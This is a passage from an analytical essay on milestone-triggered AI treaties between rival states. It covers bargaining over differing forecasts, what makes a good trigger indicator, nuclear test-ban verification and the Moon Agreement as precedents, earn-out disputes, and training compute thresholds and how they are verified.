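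Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that no state can impose peace on an opponent that prefers to fight. In their model, one state makes a final offer to a rival that is either strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and fighting costs each side a tenth of what is at stake. The first state then does better with a low offer unless it thinks the rival is at least 71 percent likely to be strong. A strong rival will reject the low offer and attack. War happens when the first state is optimistic that its rival is weak but the rival is strong, so both sides must be optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that in a wider range of models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient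 for war.

Slantchev and Tarar's objection seems right about war, but it does not justify the bet. Either government can stop a treaty by declining to sign it, and a signing is usually public, so a treaty fits Fey and Ramsay's assumptions better than a war does. The risk that talks will fail does carry over from the model of final offers. A state that expects the milestone early and is confident that its rival is sceptical might offer 25 and refuse to go higher. The rival, which privately puts the chance at 30 percent, would then turn down a treaty that would have suited both at 40.

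### What each government can see

Private information is probably a large part of any disagreement between governments about AI, because companies train and test models well before releasing them, and never release some at all. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Before a release, the developer's home government can learn things that a foreign government cannot, provided the company tells it.

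It therefore matters which state offers the treaty. If the offer comes from the state whose companies lead the field, the late-expecting state should draw an inference at least as strong as the one above, since the leader would be among the first to see signs that the trigger is near. An offer from a follower is weaker evidence, because a follower's forecast rests mostly on what everyone can see. If the late-expecting state thought a follower would make the offer with probability 0.6 when the trigger is near and 0.5 when it is not, its estimate that the trigger is near would rise only from 20 to 23 percent. An offer from a leader would also be weak evidence if its companies keep their results from the government.

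Acceptance can be informative in the same way. A state that expects the milestone late may be willing to promise to halt when it is reached because its own laboratories have hit an obstacle that its rival has not reached yet, or because it does not intend to keep the promise.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of war to states racing for superintelligence. Fearon's two main reasons why rational states fight are that each side has private information it is tempted to misrepresent, and that states have difficulty committing to a settlement. The post gives more weight to commitment, but the incentive to misrepresent is already a serious problem for a milestone bet. An early-expecting state with alarming test results can buy the halt for little more than 20 if its rival suspects nothing, but would have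 to pay at least 43 if its rival suspects as much as in the example.

Before betting, the two governments could compare evidence and see whether they still disagree. The plan that Bessent described in November 2026, to share methods of testing AI, would help only partly, because two governments can use the same test and keep the scores for their unreleased models secret. Even if they shared the scores, some disagreement would probably remain, because two teams can look at the same result and differ about whether a model that does well on a test could run a real research programme for six months. The no-trade argument would not apply to a bet on that remaining disagreement, but the bet would probably be much smaller.

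### Using a bet to expose a bluff

Governments also have reasons to misstate their forecasts in public, and an offer to bet can put pressure on them. Suppose a state that opposes an immediate halt announces that the dangerous capability has only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years. Its rival offers it 34 to agree to a halt that starts only if the capability arrives. At 5 percent, a halt that costs 100 has an expected cost of 5, so the state should be glad to sign.

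A state that refuses may believe the danger is much nearer than it says. But it may also expect a halt to cost it far more than 100, or it may distrust the judge. Or it could correctly say that the offer has made it more worried. If the offer is three times as likely when the trigger is near as when it is far, though, the state's estimate of the chance that the trigger is near should rise only from 5 to about 14 percent. The offer would have to be almost ten times as likely to raise that estimate to 34 percent, the point at which the state should refuse.

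The test also applies to alarmed governments. A state that says the trigger has an 80 percent chance of firing, and that a halt would be worth 60 to it, should be willing to give up as much as 48 in exchange. If it won't give up more than 10, it may actually believe the chance is below 17 percent.

Proposing such a bet is more useful for exposing a bluff when the proposer is known to have no private evidence, because the other side then has a hard time explaining a refusal as caution. But the governments with the most reason to suspect their rivals of bluffing are often the ones their rivals suspect of hiding something.

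### When both sides agree for incompatible reasons

Even without private information, it is odd that both states welcome an agreement to halt when only one of them wants the halt and it leaves them a combined 40 worse off if the trigger fires. If the true probability that it fires is *q*, their combined expected payoff is −40*q*, a loss of 8 if the late-expecting state's 20 percent is right and 32 if the early-expecting state's 80 percent is right. Yet at a payment of 34, each state expects to gain 14. Adding the payoffs assumes that one state's loss can be compared with the other's gain, which is debatable, but the payoffs are in units that the states could pay each other.

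Economists usually approve of a change that everyone prefers, a rule they call the Pareto principle. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that the rule is too broad, because people can share a preference for conflicting reasons, and that this "spurious unanimity" has no moral force. The argument concerns ideally reflective people who can defend their choices. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

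Under Gilboa and colleagues' "no-betting" criterion, a deal is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and there is at least one shared belief under which they would all still prefer it. In their example of a deal that fails, Ann and Bill bet one dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third, and no single probability makes the bet attractive to both. In their example of a deal that passes, a founder gives a start-up a 90 percent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 percent. The founder wants to share the risk of losing $1 million, the investor does not mind risk, and both would still sign if they agreed on 90 percent.

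The sale of a one-sided halt cannot benefit both states at any shared probability *p*, because the buyer's expected gain, 60*p*, would have to be more than the payment, and the seller's expected loss, 100*p*, would have to be less than it. A triggered halt that both states want can easily benefit both at a shared estimate. For instance, it is worth 25 to each if both put the probability at 50 percent.

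*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which every party must prefer the deal under each party's beliefs. The two tests disagree about a deal that might matter in practice. Suppose both states would want the halt, monitoring costs each of them 5, and the late-expecting state puts the chance of the capability at only 5 percent. The late-expecting state expects to lose 2.5, so the early-expecting state pays it 4 to sign. The late-expecting state then expects to gain 1.5, and the early-expecting state expects to gain 31. The deal passes the weaker test because both would gain if they shared a forecast of 50 percent. It fails the stricter one because, by the late-expecting state's forecast, the early-expecting state would lose 6.5 on average.

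| Deal | Both accept by their own forecasts | Passes the no-betting test | Passes the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered halt that both would want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same halt, with a payment to a state that doubts it will be needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-sided halt, sold for 34 | Yes | No | No |

The no-betting test seems better for treaties. It allows an alarmed state to pay a doubtful one to join a scheme that would protect both. Applying it requires knowing only how much the parties value the outcomes, not their real forecasts, which is a practical advantage because governments keep their forecasts secret.

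One can reasonably argue against applying either test. Gilboa and colleagues describe a view on which a probability is only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices and has no separate meaning. On that view, a difference in forecasts deserves the same respect as a difference in tastes, and a bet on the trigger is no worse than swapping an apple for a banana. They call the view coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's, which they rarely do with tastes. Studying war, Fey and Ramsay showed that a model of rational leaders with different priors gives the same best choices as a model of leaders who share a prior but process information imperfectly. An outsider watching two states bet therefore cannot easily tell a reasonable difference of outlook from an error.

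The case for respecting each side's beliefs is stronger on grounds of authority, because no one has both a better forecast than the United States and China and the right to impose it on them. Gilboa said in an interview for the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) that the original paper on no-betting Pareto was only meant to give reasons to rethink the standard analysis, and that it offered no practical advice on regulating markets. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later argued that the original definition may be too narrow for people who do not hold precise probabilities. Most governments probably do not hold them.

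The tests also leave out everyone who does not sign. If the halt spares the rest of the world a danger worth more than 40, the bet is good for humanity as a whole even though the two signatories are jointly worse off. The argument for the treaty then rests on the benefit to others, and would be just as strong if the two states had never agreed.

### Signing now or waiting for evidence

Two states that disagree can also wait and see who is right. *Waiting to Persuade*, a 2004 article by the economist Muhamet Yildiz, shows how this can delay an agreement that both want. In its model, each party is too optimistic about its bargaining power and learns as time passes. This optimism causes delay when the parties also expect to learn and are patient enough to wait for it, but it need not do so alone.

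Suppose two states both want a triggered halt, which would bring them 100 units of gain in total, but disagree over who will accept more inspections. Each believes that a year of new evidence has an 80 percent chance of persuading the other, in which case it would get 70 units, and that it would otherwise get 30. Each therefore expects 62 from waiting. If a year's delay destroys a tenth of the gains, waiting is still worth about 56 to each, so no division of 100 today can satisfy both. If it destroys a fifth, waiting is worth just under 50 to each, and they can agree now. A government that thinks the capability may arrive within the year should expect delay to destroy a large share of the gains, but one that expects it in twenty years will be in no hurry.

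In a pure bet, neither side expects to get better terms by waiting. The state that expects the milestone early thinks new evidence will alarm its rival, which will then demand more in exchange for the halt. The state that expects it late thinks new evidence will reassure its rival, which will then offer less. Each wants to sign before the other realizes it is wrong, and that eagerness is a reason for suspicion.

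Forethought's paper concerns a different group of deals that the parties must make early or not at all. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about proportional changes in what it holds, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a promise of 5,000 each. The deal is a form of insurance that appeals to both countries even if they agree on the odds, and it would pass the no-betting test.

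Such a deal becomes harder to make as the leader becomes clear. Forethought measures the surplus, which is what remains of 10,000 units of resources after each side gets the least it would accept. The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 879 at 99 percent, when the leader would demand at least 91 percent of the resources. Waiting also shrinks the expected surplus. If one side's chance of winning is 90 percent today and equally likely to be 85 or 95 percent next year, next year's expected surplus is about 5,590.

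Mutual optimism does little harm here. If each government were convinced it had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would settle for about 1,585 units, and there would still be plenty to share. An even split would fail only if at least one put its chance above about 92 percent. But this depends on how much the governments dislike risk. If they cared only about the average number of units, an even split would fail if either thought it was more likely than not to win.

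Waiting does more harm with some treaties than with others. If two states put off a one-sided bet until their forecasts converge, they can no longer make it, but they have lost only a deal whose combined value to them was negative. If they put off sharing power until one of them is clearly ahead, they lose an agreement both would have valued. A triggered halt that both want is closer to the power-sharing case, because a state that is sure of winning may no longer want to stop.

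Forethought's paper also warns against signing too early. It suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 percent, and letting the parties void a deal that was clearly ill-judged at the time. Both ideas would suit a milestone treaty, which could limit the length of the first halt or allow a review if one side turns out to have hidden its test results. The paper's view of whether two great powers could enforce such deals is "more hopeful than not". A reader of the newsletter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that stronger parties have often broken their earlier deals throughout history.

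## What an indicator must do before rivals will stake a treaty on it

In the calculations so far, the two states can only guess at the chance that the trigger fires, not change it. But after signing, a state that would lose from the halt has a reason to lower that chance, and a state that wants the halt may have a reason to raise it. How easily they can do this depends on the indicator.

### Five requirements

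Both states must be able to observe the indicator. A state that has given something up in exchange for a halt needs to know when the halt is due, and its rival needs to be able to check the claim that it is due. If one state sees the indicator months before the other, it has private information, and the other would be making a mistake to bet against it.

Neither state should be able to move the indicator easily. Football leagues forbid players to bet on their own matches because players can influence the result, but a treaty can't exclude the states that influence the indicator, since they are the only parties to the bet.

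The indicator must trigger when the dangerous capability arrives, and only then. The state that expects the capability early would give up as much as 48 for a one-sided halt with a reliable trigger, but at most 36 if it expected the trigger to miss the capability one time in four. A false alarm harms the state that expects the capability late, because that state stops its programme unnecessarily.

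The indicator must cross the threshold early enough for the states to act. Suppose inspectors take six months to confirm a crossing, and laboratories need only four months to go from the threshold to the dangerous capability. The treaty's halt on training would then begin two months after the dangerous model was built. By then somebody might have copied its weights, and the halt would not remove the copies.

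Finally, the definition must remain usable as the technology changes. This is harder for a milestone bet than for most contracts, because the bet is possible only when the signatories' timelines differ, so one of them expects to be using the definition decades from now.

### What it is worth to move the indicator

Suppose a state would lose 100 if a treaty's trigger fired, and the trigger has a 50 percent chance of firing if nobody interferes. If the state could cut that chance to 20 percent by concealment or delay, its expected loss would fall from 50 to 20, so it should be willing to spend up to 30 on doing so. It could do this without falsifying anything, for example by postponing a test or keeping its strongest model away from the testers until the treaty expires.

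The incentive grows with the cost of the halt. The state that staked 680 for a payment of 34 did so because it thought the trigger was unlikely. If the chance later rose to 50 percent, cutting it to 20 percent would be worth 204 to that state, six times the payment it received for signing.

The state that expects the milestone sooner has the opposite incentive. If the halt is worth 60 to that state, raising the chance of a halt from 50 to 80 percent is worth 18. If a model from either country can trigger the halt, that state could raise the chance by building the model itself, so the treaty would reward it for creating what the halt was supposed to prevent.

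Penalties can offset the incentive to conceal. Suppose the treaty treats the trigger as met whenever inspectors catch a state hiding evidence. If the probability of being caught is *d*, the state expects to lose 100*d* + 20(1 − *d*) by concealing, compared with 50 if it is honest. Concealment is then the better choice only if *d* is below 37.5 percent. The treaty therefore needs inspectors, but they can deter this state even if they are more likely to miss concealment than to catch it.

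Rivals might still sign a treaty that both know can be evaded. If concealment cuts the chance that the indicator fires by three-fifths, that chance falls from 80 to 32 percent on the early-expecting state's forecast and from 20 to 8 percent on the late-expecting state's. The range of acceptable payments then falls from 20–48 to about 8–19, before counting the cost of hiding, and the early-expecting state pays less for a less reliable halt. A loophole that only one side knows about is worse. If the early-expecting state pays 34 for a halt that is worth only 19 to it, it loses 15 on average even if its forecast of the technology is right.

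### How the requirements conflict

An indicator that does well on one requirement usually does badly on another. Outsiders can most easily count inputs such as chips and electricity, but the danger lies in what a finished model can do. (Of the two main candidates for AI, training compute is easier to count and a capability test is closer to the danger.)

Letting rivals observe a measurement also makes it easier to manipulate. To check the measurement, a rival has to know exactly how the testers make it, and a laboratory that also knows this can train a model to score just below the threshold. Testers could keep the details secret, but then the state that loses the bet could not check the result.

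Setting the threshold early gives the states time to act, but the earlier the warning, the more often it will be false.

A narrow definition leaves little to argue about at signing, but it goes out of date. A broad one lasts longer, but the states need a judge they both trust to interpret it.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to measure the other's yields from abroad. Parties to a milestone-triggered agreement would face the same measurement problem, although exceeding the 1974 limit was a violation and did not trigger new restrictions.

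According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining inside the American government. The director of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily have monitored any of the three. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with American weapons work. The limit took effect only in 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the threshold. A milestone treaty would leave a similar gap before its restrictions began, and a state could use that time to finish whatever the halt would forbid.

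American analysts estimated the yield of a Soviet nuclear test from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size in Nevada and the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why this method overestimated Soviet yields. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, whereas the cold, old rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The Americans had already seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300.

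The treaty's drafters had planned for this with a 1974 protocol that required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. The United States did not complete ratification, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

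The accusations probably had little basis. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same methods. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Carter administration had adopted the 1977 correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The Alaskan result counts against the Heritage account, because it came nine years before the treaty and nobody had a reason to excuse an American bomb. But the sources on the other side overlap, since Van der Vink directed the congressional study before writing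 with Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A state that wanted no more than a 1-in-40 chance of a given test being measured above the limit would have to stay at 75 kilotons, half of what the treaty allowed. A rival that wanted the same confidence before alleging a breach would have to wait for a reading of 300. The treaty excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, but that clause covered bombs that turned out larger than planned, not measurements that were too high.

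Analysts can reduce the uncertainty by combining independent measurements. If each of *Z* measurements is accurate to a factor *K*, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. But this reduces only random error. The geological error pushed every reading from Kazakhstan in the same direction, and the remedy was to explode a device of known yield at the site.

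The Reagan administration preferred to measure tests on the spot with CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The administration put CORRTEX's accuracy at a factor of 1.3, which would shrink the band to about 115–195 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that calibrated seismic stations could do about as well without foreign staff at each test. CORRTEX was also sensitive to placement, since an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb shifted the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

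In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX on an American test. CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, but the State Department declared the test within the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. A second experiment followed at the Soviet site on 14 September, and the White House presented both experiments as proof that CORRTEX worked (Reagan Library, 1988). Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocols provide for seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

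The two governments needed sixteen years to agree on how to measure a quantity with a clear physical definition. Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay on politics more than physics. They argue that officials who opposed further limits on testing treated measurement uncertainty as evidence of cheating. An official who wanted a halt to begin could similarly treat uncertainty in an AI indicator as evidence that the milestone had been reached.

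### A trigger with no measure

Article 11(5) of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) requires the parties to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of lunar resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The agreement sets this trigger without saying how to measure feasibility. One government could date feasibility from the first robot that extracts water from lunar soil, and another from the first company that sells lunar material at a profit, which might come decades later.

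The words "about to" also make the trigger a forecast, so states that disagree about when mining will come will disagree about whether the trigger has been met. A milestone is meant to let them stop arguing about timing. An AI treaty that required a halt when a dangerous capability was "near" would have the same defect unless it named a test result that counted as near.

Article 11(6) asks parties to report any resources they find, but only as far as "feasible and practicable". Under Article 18, a third of the parties can request a review conference, which meets if a majority agrees. The conference must consider how to implement the promise of a regime, but it doesn't have to decide that the time for one has come.

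The Moon Agreement's vagueness was largely deliberate. Marboe (2016), in *The End of the Concept of "Common Heritage of Mankind"*, explains that the agreement leaves the content of its central principle mostly open, and that it is unclear whether mining must wait until a regime exists. It is also unclear whether the regime would have to be a treaty. In November 2015 the United States passed a law that let its citizens own and sell the space resources they extract. Thirteen of the agreement's sixteen parties attended the UN legal meeting on space the following April. Very few mentioned mining in the general exchange of views, though some raised it later under the agenda item on the UN space treaties.

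The Moon Agreement is an imperfect test of a vague trigger, because the states best able to mine the Moon never joined. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) counts 17 parties, without the United States, Russia or China, and attributes the major powers' refusal to disputes over the agreement's scope, the principle that lunar resources belong to all mankind, and advance notice of missions. The United States proposed 60 days' notice in 1972 and the Soviet Union opposed it, so the negotiators could not agree even on a simple way of observing each other. The count excludes Saudi Arabia, whose withdrawal took effect on 5 January 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*.

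States have meanwhile moved on to softer rules. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that a UN working group published a consolidated draft of non-binding principles on space resources in September 2026, ahead of a session in April 2027. The group did not need to settle whether mining is about to become feasible before writing them.

### When one side runs the thing it is betting on

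Buyers and sellers of companies often make a bet much like the one in the treaty. When a seller expects a new product to succeed and the buyer doubts it, the buyer pays part of the price at once and promises the rest, called an earn-out, if the product reaches agreed milestones. The buyer then owns the company, so it controls the work that determines whether it must pay the earn-out. A state is in the same position if its own laboratories might trigger a halt it does not want.

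Sellers collect little of this money. A 2024 study by SRS Acquiom, a firm that advises on takeovers, found that buyers had paid 21 percent of the maximum in 100 recent deals outside the life sciences (S&P Global, 2025). The figure was 19 percent in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals (SRS Acquiom, 2025). Most earn-outs that come due pay something, and Jenkins, on the DealLawyers.com blog, put the typical payment in those cases at about half the maximum.

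The low total does not prove that buyers sabotage milestones, because sellers who accept an earn-out tend to be optimists and many products fail whoever runs them. The disputes are better evidence. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* describes earn-outs as a frequent source of disputes, especially over whether the buyer gave the business the promised support. SRS Acquiom (2024) found that about 1 in 27 claims ended in formal arbitration or a lawsuit, up from 1 in 100 two years earlier, but this figure covers all post-takeover claims and is only a loose guide to earn-outs.

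The largest earn-out award in the history of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, came from a case about surgical robots. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health on 1 April 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Auris's devices. The FDA then changed the route to clearance for some robots and none of the milestones was reached, as Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) recounts. Auris's former shareholders sued, and in September 2024 a Delaware judge awarded them over $1 billion. The judge found that Johnson & Johnson had fraudulently induced the deal and had broken its promise to prioritise the approvals "almost immediately", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *J&J's Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion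 Robot Deal* (2025).

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment on 12 January 2026 but reversed the part about the first milestone, which accounted for $300 million. The contract had named a particular route to approval that became unavailable, and the court held that Johnson & Johnson had no implied duty to try another (Crofton, Croke and Lin 2026, *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award*). The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won it. The shareholders could recover for the buyer's lack of effort, but not for the milestone whose definition had gone out of date. A treaty that named a particular AI test could fail in the same way if laboratories stopped building the kind of model the test was written for.

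Courts have also had to value milestones that one party prevented from being tested fairly. The drug company Alexion bought another company and then ended a programme that could have earned the sellers $800 million in milestone payments. In 2025 a judge set damages by multiplying each payment by the probability that Alexion would have reached the milestone. In a takeover this roughly cancels the gain from cheating, because each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses.

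The same rule would not deter cheating on a one-sided halt. A state that cuts the chance of the trigger firing from 50 to 20 percent saves 30, while its rival, which values the halt at 60, loses 18. After paying 18 in damages, the cheating state is still 12 better off, so the treaty would need to base the penalty on the cheater's gain.

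## Training compute as the indicator

A state has less room to cheat on an indicator that its rival can measure independently. Training compute comes closest to this among proposed AI indicators, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Treaty drafters have used it since at least 2023, but to limit the size of training runs rather than to decide when a limit should begin. It works better as a limit than as a trigger.

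### What the parties count

Inspectors would compare the threshold with the total number of operations that went into a model, so the drafters have to say which operations count. Most large models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

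The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts both stages of training and any other process that adjusts the model's weights.

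Draft treaties also specify how to count operations. Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so a developer could make a run look smaller by converting its operation count to the equivalent in a more precise format. A run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations, but the MIRI draft counts all 10^24 because it requires parties to use the higher figure. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting operations in other formats.

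### Declaring a run and checking the declaration

Suppose two states agree that a halt will begin when any developer's training run passes 10^28 FLOP. They would need a lower reporting threshold, say 10^27, so that neither was surprised when a run reached the trigger. A developer planning a run above the reporting threshold would tell its government, which would tell the other state. During the run, inspectors would keep a total by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the time elapsed. The halt could begin when the total passed 10^28, or when a developer declared a plan to pass it, which would be before the model existed.

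The MIRI draft enforces its limits with a similar procedure. Each state reports any run above 10^22 FLOP to a joint technical body before the run starts, and provides the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

The parties also have to look for training runs that nobody declared. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used chips, and would update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Miotti's draft would have states report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate a protocol for independent investigators.

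Outsiders can check part of this without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that the centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second in real training. At that speed, the whole site could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, so no training run there could have used more than that in that time.

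This gives only an upper limit on how much training a site has done. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. In satellite images, a site doing that looks much like one doing a single enormous run or answering customers' questions, so inspectors have to see inside to tell the difference. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first and later replacing some of it with tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. They expect good versions of that technology to take two to five years to develop.

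A lower compute limit requires more intrusive checks. According to Scher and colleagues, clusters of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 10,000 would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only a little over a day to reach 10^24. States could therefore do much of the enforcement of a 10^26 limit with satellites and power records, while a 10^24 limit also requires sales records, interviews and inspections of small sites.

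Estimates for individual models are less reliable, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Where developers published too little, it estimated compute from the models' test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, a larger error than seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were supposed to have.

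Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that publishing the information would do the company some competitive harm. A treaty would have to impose that harm on every developer, including those whose governments see their methods as a national asset.

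### Why drafters choose compute over capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they chose compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a model's abilities before training. Developers know in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take, so a compute limit can stop a run before it starts.

The timing matters to Scher and colleagues because a halt that begins after somebody has trained a dangerous model would have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one, and running a model takes far fewer chips. A model that could automate AI research would be worse still, because it could find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues also value a numerical threshold because the parties cannot argue over how to interpret it, and they cite the 150-kiloton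 limit as a precedent.

This argument is strong for a limit on training but weaker for a trigger, because a trigger can rely on tests of existing models, with the threshold set early enough to leave a buffer. The parties would only need to notice that the current model was getting close to the abilities that concern them, without predicting the next model's abilities exactly. This approach fails if abilities can jump a long way between one model and the next. How much a government should prefer compute as a trigger therefore depends largely on whether it expects such jumps.

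Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a low threshold. A state that expects dangerous models to arrive late would have good reason to refuse a low threshold.

### The lines drawn so far

Drafters and legislators have chosen levels spread over five orders of magnitude.

| Text | Level (FLOP) | What happens above it | A model already above it |
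|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | 10^21 | Developers must show that they have safeguards | GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | 10^24 | Ban | GPT-4 |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^22 | Report and approval before the run | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models | No published figure |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^24 | Ban on new training runs | Grok 4 |
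| European Union's AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Extra duties for developers | GPT-4 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Grok 3, about 4.6 × 10^26 |

Developers had already exceeded every proposed compute limit on new training runs when it was set. When Miotti proposed a ban, GPT-4 had used about 21 times the permitted compute. When Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed theirs, Grok 4 had used about 500 times the permitted compute. They set the limit this low deliberately, to leave room for algorithms to improve, and they note that the 1922 naval treaty made its signatories scrap warships.

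The largest runs have grown since. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's total chip supply that its Claude Mythos model used about the same amount, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The largest known run therefore used about a thousand times the compute at which the two treaty drafts' bans begin, and about ten times California's threshold.

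A milestone-triggered agreement that used any of these levels would take effect on the day it was signed, making it an immediate ban. States that wanted a real milestone in December 2026 would need a higher threshold, perhaps 10^28.

States using training compute as a trigger would also need exact figures. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP, or one octillion, before June 2027. A figure of "nearly an octillion" is too imprecise to settle that question, and states would dispute it much harder if a halt under a treaty depended on the answer.

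### How a fixed line loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, or by a factor of 27 over three years. At that rate, a developer who kept to a limit of 10^26 FLOP until the end of 2029 could by then build a model as capable as one that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today, which is almost three times the GPT-6 Astra run.

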